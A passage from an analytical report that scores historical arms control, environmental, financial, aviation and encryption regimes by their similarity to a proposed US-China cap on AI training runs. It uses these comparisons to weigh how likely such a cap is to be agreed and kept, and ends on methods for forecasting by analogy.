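Pace scores 0.1, because by the 1990s the technology was old and widely known. Distributional stakes score 0.2, because the United States and Russia both had enormous stockpiles and little use for them.

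The convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both years behind schedule. In 2018 the British government accused Russia of making small amounts of Novichok, another nerve agent, during the previous decade. Most of that period falls after the convention's first ten years, so the convention counts as kept here. If Russia began within those ten years, the convention should count as broken, so forecasters should try both scores.

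### The Biological Weapons Convention and its failed protocol

The governments that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention deliberately left out inspections. Useful inspections would have been too intrusive for the Soviet Union, and the United States did not press hard for them. It had already decided to give up its own biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, and according to Vaynman and Volpe, it assumed Moscow would have few reasons to cheat.

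The Soviet government disagreed, and after signing the treaty it expanded its programme and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The case counts as an agreement reached but not kept, and it is the clearest example of a great power using civilian technology as cover. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than this one.

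The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention scores 0.75 on dual use and 1 on verifiability. It scores only 0.1 on distributional stakes, because neither side thought it was asking the other to give up anything important. The three scores for private firms are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Pace scores 0.6. Scientists learned to genetically modify living organisms in 1973, the year after the signing, but the convention still covers the new methods because it bans weapons by their purpose.

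States later tried to add inspections through a protocol, which is better treated as a separate case. By 2000, American regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs, and armed forces were studying biotechnology for energy, materials and electronics. The equipment had spread, according to one account, to "almost every corner of the world". In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the talks collapsed, so the case counts as an agreement not reached. Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002, when the member states settled for annual meetings instead.

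Chemical companies helped design inspections, while drug and biotechnology companies strongly opposed them. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this difference to the age of the industries. By the 1990s, a chemical plant contained few secrets that competitors did not already know, but a single inspection could expose years of a biotechnology laboratory's research. AI companies look much more like the biotechnology firms, so they will probably be less helpful to negotiators than the chemical industry was.

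Under the counting rules, that difference counts toward verifiability. The protocol scores 1 on it and chemicals score 0.5, while the two industries get the same three scores for private firms. The protocol also scores 0.75 on pace, 0.4 on distributional stakes and 0.9 on dual use, which is the closest of any case here to AI.

### The Washington and London naval treaties

In the Washington treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and its guns and armour made it easy to tell from a cargo ship. But observers could not easily estimate the weight of a finished ship, and Japan built some cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. Verifiability scores 0.2.

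Vaynman and Volpe rate ships as used everywhere, but with military versions that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones. Nuclear technology is used almost nowhere, but its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. AI is both widely used and hard to distinguish, so ships and nuclear technology each share one of its two difficulties and score 0.5 on dual use.

Governments owned the warships, but private yards built many of them and lost orders under the Washington treaty. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist to work against a further agreement at the 1927 Geneva conference. The three parts of the private-firms score are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, a closer match to AI than any other case here. Pace scores 0.4. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies raced to build those instead, until the London treaty closed the gap eight years later, in 1930.

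Distributional stakes score 0.7. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as an insult and a danger, though the American and British promise not to build new bases in much of the western Pacific partly compensated for it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty had taken effect in August 1923, so the powers had observed its battleship limits for 13 years, and it counts as kept. If the London treaty were scored as a separate case, it would count as not kept, because its cruiser limits lasted only six years.

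Japan objected that the 1922 battleship ratio kept it permanently behind. An AI cap set at the same size for both countries would instead give China formal equality in the largest training runs. The leader would be the party most likely to feel cheated, as Britain might have been if it had agreed to keep no more battleships than Japan.

### American and Russian missile limits

The Soviet Union and the United States first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. By then the missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like the space programme's launch pads, and satellites could count them. Rockets also had few other uses. The case therefore scores 0 on dual use and 0.1 on verifiability, the easiest of the seven cases on both measures. Governments owned the missiles and bought them from a few contractors, who lost some business under the limits, so the three scores for private firms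 are 0, 0 and 0.5.

Pace scores 0.45. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers, but each side could put several warheads on one missile, and within about seven years the largest Soviet missile could carry ten. Distributional stakes score 0.4. Both countries considered the weapons vital, but their forces were roughly equal and each could already destroy the other.

The limits held for a long time. The two governments observed the 1972 freeze and then its unratified successor until 1986, when the United States exceeded the successor's ceiling. They kept START, the 1991 treaty that cut their arsenals, from 1994 until it expired in 2009, and New START replaced it in 2011. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 and stopped sharing data, though it said it would stay within the numbers. By then the treaty had passed the ten-year mark, so the case counts as kept. (A separate ban on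 medium-range missiles took effect in 1988 and also passed the test, but the United States accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019.)

New START expired in February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear forces without limits for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports at the time of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Little seems to have come of it. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better deal that included China. The newspaper's source said that by August the two governments were not talking about it at all. This is a Russian account, but Trump has said publicly that he wants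 China in the next treaty.

China has less reason to join. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

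China is behind in warheads, and it seems to prefer catching up to accepting a limit. This is a reason to doubt that it would welcome an AI cap because it is behind in AI too.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Several leaders of AI companies have suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. The agency is also the most frequently discussed model in the nuclear part of the literature, though Hatz found that most works discussing it stress its limits. The agency has struggled to enforce its rules, and software is harder to track than uranium.

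AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that the whole comparison is misleading. Its first objection is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI could be used in almost every industry. This objection is right, and it is the main reason the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a moderate match on dual use.

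The article also argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that a few suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come close, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. Both are serious problems for a plan to keep AI from other countries, but they matter less for a cap between two countries that already have chips, at least until a third country builds large data centres.

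The remaining objection is that getting even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so there is an obvious line to defend, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* has some evidence that obvious lines help. Germany and Britain both refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War, but their attempts to avoid bombing civilians failed. Scharre, following the economist Thomas Schelling, thinks "no gas" worked because it was simple. Fear of retaliation also mattered, since Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

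A training cap could never be that simple. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling, but nothing special happens at that number, and the paper proposes that experts revise it regularly. Limits on battleship tonnage and launcher counts were arbitrary too, yet governments kept to them for more than a decade. The failures Scharre describes were mostly rules about how to use a weapon in battle, which may be harder to follow than a peacetime limit on how many to build.

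Zaidi and Dafoe raise a difference that worries me-too comparisons with missile treaties more than any of these.

Once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. The superpowers had reached that point by 1972 and could stop building more without losing much security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, where a better model may always be worth having.

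Hatz's defence of the analogy does not need the two technologies to be alike, and it survives most of this. She collects warnings, including one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and doubts that an AI laboratory could keep its key ideas secret for long. She also accepts that one history is a small sample, and that its most relevant part may change faster than researchers can write about it.

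In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich questions whether nuclear technology ever had the clear lines between peaceful and military use that critics attribute to it. She points out that most proliferation crises were arguments about where peaceful use ends. Governments drew the lines by bargaining, and they adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. They took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency.

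A case can offer many lessons and still deserve modest weight in a forecast. The AI Frontiers article recommends standards bodies like the one for civil aviation, which may well be good advice about what to negotiate, but it doesn't change the odds of a cap.

### Which cases are most like a cap on AI training

The table gives the scores for all seven cases. The three numbers for private firms are ownership, number of firms and firms' interests.

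| Case | Dual use | Verifiability | Private firms | Pace | Stakes | Reached | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on AI training** | 1 | 0.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75, 1, 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes, doubtful |
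| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.75, 1, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | No | – |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Missile limits, from 1972 | 0 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

Five of the seven negotiations produced an agreement, but a list of famous cases can't supply a base rate.

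Each case's rank depends on its average difference from AI across the five features. The biological weapons protocol differs by 0.1 on dual use, 0.25 on verifiability, 0.5 on private firms, 0.2 on pace and 0.5 on stakes, so its average difference is 1.55 ÷ 5 = 0.31.

| Rank | Case | Average difference | Closest to AI on | Furthest from AI on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological weapons protocol | 0.31 | Dual use | Private firms, stakes |
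| 2 | Baruch Plan | 0.37 | Stakes | Private firms |
| 3= | Biological Weapons Convention | 0.41 | Dual use, verifiability | Stakes |
| 3= | Naval treaties | 0.41 | Stakes | Verifiability, pace |
| 5 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0.46 | Verifiability | Pace |
| 6 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 0.51 | Dual use, verifiability | Pace |
| 7 | Missile limits | 0.63 | Private firms, pace, stakes | Dual use |

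Changing one score by 0.2 moves a case's average by 0.04, which is enough to reorder some closely ranked cases but not to bring the missile limits near the top of the ranking.

Adding uncertainty about the problem as a sixth feature makes every case look less like AI. A cap on AI scores about 0.9 for uncertainty. The battleship, missile and nerve gas cases score 0.1, because admirals and generals knew very well what those weapons could do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty scores 0.2, the two biological cases 0.4 and the Baruch Plan 0.5. The order of the cases stays the same, except that the Biological Weapons Convention moves ahead of the naval treaties.

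The ranking fits the outcomes suspiciously well. The two failed negotiations come first, the broken treaty ties for third, and the remaining treaties were all kept. That could mean the features matter, but hindsight may have shaped the scores. It is easy to call biological weapons impossible to verify once you know that the Soviet Union hid a huge programme, or to call the Baruch Plan hopelessly lopsided once you know that Stalin turned it down.

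This kind of hindsight could most easily distort the scores for verifiability and stakes. Without those two scores, the biological weapons protocol still ranks first and the missile limits still rank last, but the Baruch Plan falls from second to fifth.

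## Scoring environmental, financial, aviation and information technology regimes

Governments owned or closely controlled most of the weapons in the arms control cases, but companies own nearly all of frontier AI. A forecaster should therefore also look at regimes for things held mostly by private firms, such as ozone-depleting chemicals, bank loans, airliners and encryption software. Hatz lists the international civil aviation body and financial standard-setters among the models already used in proposals for AI institutions.

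The scores use the same scales as before and describe each problem as it stood when governments made the agreement. The ten-year test again starts from the date the central limit took effect. An added rule gives a dual-use score of 0 to subjects with no military side worth limiting, such as refrigerator chemicals and bank capital.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 two chemists hypothesized that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, spent the next decade arguing for delay. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why the company stopped.

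By the late 1970s, CFCs were no longer very profitable. The United States had phased out most aerosol uses, leaving factories with spare capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some alternatives but dropped the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists calculated that growing production would cause serious damage, and its environmental manager for CFCs believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

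In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit. It still denied any immediate danger, but said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if there were incentives to make them. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them, so profit margins would be higher. Customers would hardly notice, because a tenfold price rise would add $18, or less than 4%, to the price of a $500 refrigerator that contained $2 worth of CFCs. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes that DuPont could not create alone.

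DuPont's rivals were slower to support the treaty. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Once governments had signed, thirteen producers pooled their safety tests of the replacements while competing to sell them. DuPont spent over $30 million on replacements in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

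The 1987 schedule was fairly mild, requiring a freeze at 1986 levels, then a 20% cut, and a further 30% cut by mid-1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported. But Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members tighten the schedule without a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote binds all of them, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised members. By 1992 they had moved the deadline for industrialised countries to end CFC production to January 1996. This voting rule would not work in an agreement between only the United States and China, because both would have to agree to reach two-thirds.

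Trade rules encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 members had to ban CFC imports from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries too. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. Every country eventually signed, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Two governments that agreed on an AI cap could similarly withhold chips from third countries that refused to observe it, but that would not help much if one of the two were cheating.

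The major powers' compliance with the limit is less clear than the treaty's reputation suggests. Russia inherited the obligations of the Soviet Union, which had joined in 1988. In May 1995 Russia gave notice that it would miss the 1996 deadline (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*). It had not ratified the latest amendments, but the earlier deadline still bound it. *Decision X/26* of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) records that Russia consumed nearly 14,000 tonnes of banned chemicals in 1996, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. Russia also missed its later targets for 1999 and 2000, and finished the phase-out only in time for the 2001 figures (UNEP, *Decision XIV/35*).

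The treaty took effect in January 1989, so Russia broke the tightened limit in year eight. Russia was probably well within the original limit, since World Bank figures show its production of ozone-depleting chemicals falling from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998. The case counts as kept here, with the same doubt as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a forecaster should try both codings. Russia's failure was also unusually mild. It admitted the problem in advance, gained no advantage, and closed its factories after donors paid. A government that broke an AI cap would probably do so secretly and for gain.

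Verifiability scores 0.2 because CFCs came from a limited number of plants and scientists anywhere can measure them in the air, which is how they discovered later cheating. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes unexpected emissions of one CFC between 2012 and 2017, probably from illegal production after 2010. About 60% of these emissions came from eastern China. They fall outside the ten-year test. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that detection could become harder.

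The three scores for private firms are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The third score would have been at least 0.75 in 1980, so firms' interests can change within a few years. Pace scores 0.2 and stakes 0.4.

When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. A year earlier, DuPont thought it would take many more years to understand the problem. Uncertainty therefore scores 0.6, higher than in any of the arms control cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success partly to clear scientific consensus, but that describes the 1990s better than 1987.

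### Looking for a substitute for frontier AI

Governments could phase out CFCs without giving up refrigerators because the damage to ozone was a side effect, and chemists could make substitutes that did less damage and still cooled food. In AI, the abilities that governments fear are close to the ones that customers and armies want.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that major powers have never clearly held back a powerful military technology unless they had a replacement ready. The naval treaties fit this pattern, since admirals who gave up battleships under them built cruisers instead. A cap on AI training therefore looks unpromising unless something can replace large training runs.

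Smaller, specialised models could replace the most capable models for some purposes, such as sorting a bank's mail, but a general who fears falling behind might still need the most capable ones. A company could also recover some of the lost ability by running its existing models for longer on each problem, but this might bring back the danger too, much as some early CFC replacements still damaged the ozone layer.

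The closest counterpart to CFC substitutes would be a training method that made a model reliably safe without making it less capable. Nobody has such a method, but one may still be possible, since CFC substitutes were not on sale in 1986 either. However, DuPont already knew which compounds to work on and roughly how long they would take, and no AI company can give a comparable estimate.

If a laboratory found a safe method that its rivals lacked, it would profit from a rule requiring everyone to use it, and the politics could change quickly. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance between environmentalists and a self-interested company "the green and the greedy". A similar alliance would help with a rule about how companies train models, but much less with a cap on model size.

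### The Basel capital accords

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Their capital, largely shareholders' money, absorbs losses before depositors do. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from a dozen rich countries, agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

The committee has no legal authority, so each country had to write the rule into its own regulations. All the regulators feared a bank failure that would spread across borders, but each also worried that strict rules at home would send business abroad. American and British officials were particularly worried about Japanese banks, which held little capital and were winning customers. In early 1987 the two countries agreed on a common standard. Other countries' banks needed access to New York and London, and a wider deal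 followed within about a year. Japan won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital.

Banks adapted to the risk weights. Under the 1988 rules, $8 million of capital could support:

| Use of the money | Risk weight | Amount allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $100 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $200 million |
| Promises to lend for under a year | 0% | No limit |

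Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a solid company as against a loan to a shaky one that paid more interest, so they had a reason to sell the solid loan and keep the shaky one. They also moved loans into separate legal entities and backed those entities with 364-day lending commitments. The banks' capital ratios looked healthy, although much of the risk could still come back to them.

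A 2004 revision of the Basel capital rules let large banks estimate risk with their own models. The British bank Northern Rock got permission to do this in the summer of 2007 and raised its dividend. By September, its customers were queuing to withdraw their money. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) points out that before the 2008 crisis, the capital reported by institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble.

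The 1988 Basel accord counts as reached, though it was not binding, and as kept, because the major countries applied its 8% minimum capital requirement for ten years from the end of 1992. But some of that compliance was only nominal. In 1998, for example, Japan changed how its banks could value shares and land, which made weak banks look stronger. A government could likewise report perfect compliance with an AI cap while its companies trained several models just under the limit and combined them.

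People have proposed copying bank rules for AI anyway. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests making developers spend on safety research in proportion to risk, much as banks hold capital against it. The banking record suggests that companies would soon relabel ordinary research as safety research. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that fixed thresholds invite strategic behaviour, and borrows a later Basel idea instead. Regulators would publish an index of how fast the industry was accelerating and would have to respond to it publicly, but could decide how much to tighten the rules. This might work within one country, but two rival countries would also argue about how each used that discretion.

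Basel scores 0 on dual use and 0.5 on verifiability, because national examiners already had access to banks' books. The three scores for private firms are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, because banks disliked holding more capital but American banks wanted their Japanese rivals to hold more too. Basel scores 0.65 on pace and 0.5 on stakes. It also scores 0.5 on uncertainty, because nobody really knew whether the 8% capital requirement was enough.

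### Civil aviation standards

In 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. The resulting convention took effect in 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends ICAO's combination of common standards and continuous oversight as a model for AI.

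The International Civil Aviation Organization relies on its member states to ground aeroplanes because it has no power to do so itself. A state must recognise another state's safety certificates if they meet the international minimum, but it can refuse those that don't. Airlines also need a foreign country's permission to fly scheduled services there. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether other governments supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add American routes. Mexico failed in 2021 and needed more than two years to regain its rating. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

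Suppose an airline could save $10 million a year by skimping on maintenance, but would lose routes worth $200 million if inspectors noticed. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above 5%. It could also cause a crash, which would kill the airline's own passengers and frighten away others. The airline also isn't harmed if a competitor is safer.

In an arms race, a side that cheats gains because the other side complies. A government that secretly trained a better model might gain a lead worth more than any punishment, and that lead could make the government harder to punish. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten with. Exclusion from markets would be a stronger threat against a company that wanted to sell an untested model in 50 countries.

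The Chicago conference also shows how little agreement depends on the technology itself. The same delegates, discussing the same aeroplanes, agreed on safety, which was close to a coordination problem, but not on who would fly where, which was a fight over shares. The Americans, who had the most aircraft, wanted open competition, while the British wanted an authority to share out the routes. Governments ended up trading routes in two-country deals.

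The safety standards count as reached and kept, although the Soviet Union stayed out until 1970, so the early record provides little evidence about Cold War rivals. Dual use scores 0.5, as for ships, and the convention excludes military aircraft. Verifiability scores 0.2, because local inspectors can examine foreign aircraft when they land. The three scores for private firms are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Pace scores 0.3, stakes 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2.

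### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government activity. Vermeer describes how that changed when academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried and failed to stop funding for this research. It then reached an understanding with the academics about security reviews, which held for a while.

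For the next two decades, the American government classified encryption products as munitions and refused to let companies export the strong ones. Then banks, hospitals and online shops began to need strong encryption, and companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Courts also began to ask whether the government could restrict software at all, since it is a form of speech.

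Software was very hard to keep inside the country. In 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption but did not stop motivated users, who worried the security agencies most. The controls also led designers to build weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and researchers were still finding security holes from this in 2023.

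Exporters could freely sell only short encryption keys, often 40 bits long, which allow 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possibilities. Faster computers made these keys easier to guess, and in 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in under four hours. The fixed limit on key length therefore gave customers less protection every year, whereas a fixed limit on AI training permits more capable models every year.

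Encryption export control was mainly an American policy, which makes it an awkward case for a forecast about treaties. In 1996 about 30 countries, including Russia but not China, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement to coordinate export controls on goods with military uses, including encryption. Its members agreed in 1998 to control mass-market software with keys above 64 bits, then dropped that limit in 2000. The United States had relaxed most of its own rules by then. The case counts as reached but not kept, because governments abandoned the limit rather than because members cheated.

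Encryption scores 1 on dual use because the same mathematics protects a bank and an army, and 1 on verifiability because inspectors cannot find every copy of a program. All three of its scores for private firms are also 1. It scores 0.9 on pace, 0.5 on stakes and 0.3 on uncertainty.

### RAND's four analogues

Vermeer's study, published by the think tank RAND in 2024, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them, and because they differ from one another. He rates each on four criteria:

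| Technology | Dangerous | Dual use | Costly to compete in | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

His conclusions depend on how AI turns out. He matches nuclear governance to dangerous, expensive AI and the Internet's light rules to low-risk AI. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommends looking to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

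Vermeer uses genetic engineering as his example of scientists restraining themselves. In the 1970s researchers voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under agreed rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The pause worked because a small community agreed about the danger. Scientists agreed much less about editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer notes that a pause on AI proposed in a 2023 letter failed almost at once, and that even many of the letter's signers ignored it.

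The study doesn't weight the criteria or estimate how likely each kind of AI is, so it can't produce a probability, and Vermeer doesn't claim that it does. Under its ratings, a frontier training run is risky, dual-use, expensive and dependent on large data centres, so it matches nuclear technology on all four criteria and encryption on only two. A capable open model that runs on a home computer matches encryption on all four. "AI" could therefore belong at either end of his table, depending on what the agreement limits.

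The criteria in the table also omit shared norms, which Vermeer thinks matter more than almost anything else, as well as the number of firms, the pace of change, and whether the parties are rivals. He treats the encryption case as a warning because it closely matches the problem of dangerous open models and ended badly. A forecaster should likewise weight a case by how similar its problem was, whether or not anyone would want to copy the solution.

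### Which AI agreements these regimes resemble

The table below adds a second AI agreement, a testing standard, for comparison. Companies would have to pass a common safety test before selling a model abroad. Military models would be exempt, as military aircraft are from aviation rules. Companies would lose much less from this standard than from a cap, and might prefer one test to dozens.

| Case | Dual use | Verifiability | Private firms | Pace | Stakes | Reached | Kept |
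|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on AI training** | 1 | 0.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.9 | – | – |
| **AI testing standard** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes, doubtful |
| Basel accord, 1988 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | Yes, non-binding | Yes, partly on paper |
| Civil aviation, 1944 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
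| Encryption controls, 1996 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes, non-binding | No |

The average differences, calculated as for arms control, depend heavily on which agreement is being forecast:

| Case | Difference from the cap | Difference from the testing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption controls | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Basel accord | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Civil aviation | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Montreal Protocol | 0.63 | 0.33 |
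| Average of the seven arms control cases | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Closest arms control case | 0.31 (biological weapons protocol) | 0.28 (Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

For a cap on training, aviation and ozone deserve less weight than most arms control cases. The Montreal Protocol is about as far from the cap as the missile limits are, though counting uncertainty as a sixth feature brings it somewhat closer, at 0.57. It is one of the least similar cases available, even though people cite it as proof that the world can limit a dangerous technology.

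Encryption comes out closest to the cap of all eleven cases, which is slightly suspicious. Anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program, but a very large training run needs a building full of scarce chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software and data are easy to copy, while the supply chain behind AI has several chokepoints. Vermeer's criterion of physical assets captures this distinction, which the five features mostly miss. Adding that criterion as a sixth feature, with a score of 0.25 for the cap and 1 for encryption, raises the difference between the two from 0.21 to 0.30. This partly counts verifiability twice, but the larger difference seems more accurate.

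Aviation and banking deserve more weight than arms control as precedents for a testing standard, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty scores nearly as high and small changes to the scores could change the order. Aviation is also a good precedent for sharing accident reports, as long as the accidents are commercial and don't reveal a military weakness. Banking is the better guide to how companies might respond to a test once they know its contents.

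For a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that make up a trained model), encryption controls should count for more than any treaty about missiles or warships, because anyone can copy a file once it has been posted. The Montreal Protocol would become a much better match for a narrower ban on one hazardous way of training models if companies had a safer method to sell.

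## Turning scores into weights and a forecast

Encryption controls differ from a cap on AI training by 0.21 on average, and the Montreal Protocol differs by 0.63. Encryption controls should count for more, but the two scores don't determine whether they should count twice as much or twenty times as much. Forecasting researchers, economists and medical statisticians have developed methods for setting such weights, and these methods make quite different assumptions about what can be learned from past cases.

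### Asking experts for analogies

People who reason from history tend to find one case that supports their view and stop looking. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a procedure meant to prevent this. Across eight conflicts, experts who used the procedure predicted the outcome correctly 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who relied on unaided judgement. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. Letting experts work together did not improve accuracy.

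Green and Armstrong (2004) explain the steps in a working paper of the same title. An administrator writes a short description of the new situation and recruits experts, preferably five or more. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the new situation, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome it points to. The administrator then applies a fixed rule to get a forecast. In the test, the rule was to adopt the outcome of the analogy the expert rated most similar.

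The conflicts were real and included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and two countries close to fighting over a dam. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time, so the unaided experts barely beat chance. The gains from analogies were uneven. Experts who used them were right 92% of the time on the dam dispute but 8% on the takeover, and they did worse than the unaided experts on the nurses' dispute.

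Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They moved experts who could not think of an analogy into the unaided group. If those experts knew less about the subject, moving them could have made the analogy method look better than it is. But they were slightly more accurate than the rest of the unaided group, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

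Relying on the closest analogy alone is a bigger problem for a treaty forecast. The closest analogy to a cap on AI training is the limits on encryption, which did not last, so this rule would give the cap a 0% chance of being kept. An administrator could get a probability by asking five experts for the closest analogy and counting how many pick a regime that lasted, but that would mostly measure how much the experts disagree.

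The most similar case may also be too recent to be informative. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, it relied on the port of Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site. Milford Haven had not been running long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. For the same reason, a forecaster should not score a limit as kept until its ten years are up.

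The description of the target matters too. Green and Armstrong also applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". One danger is that somebody looking for analogies to an "alarm" will think of false alarms. Similarly, somebody looking for analogies to the "AI arms race" will think of arms races and may never consider bank capital.

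### Weighting a whole class of cases

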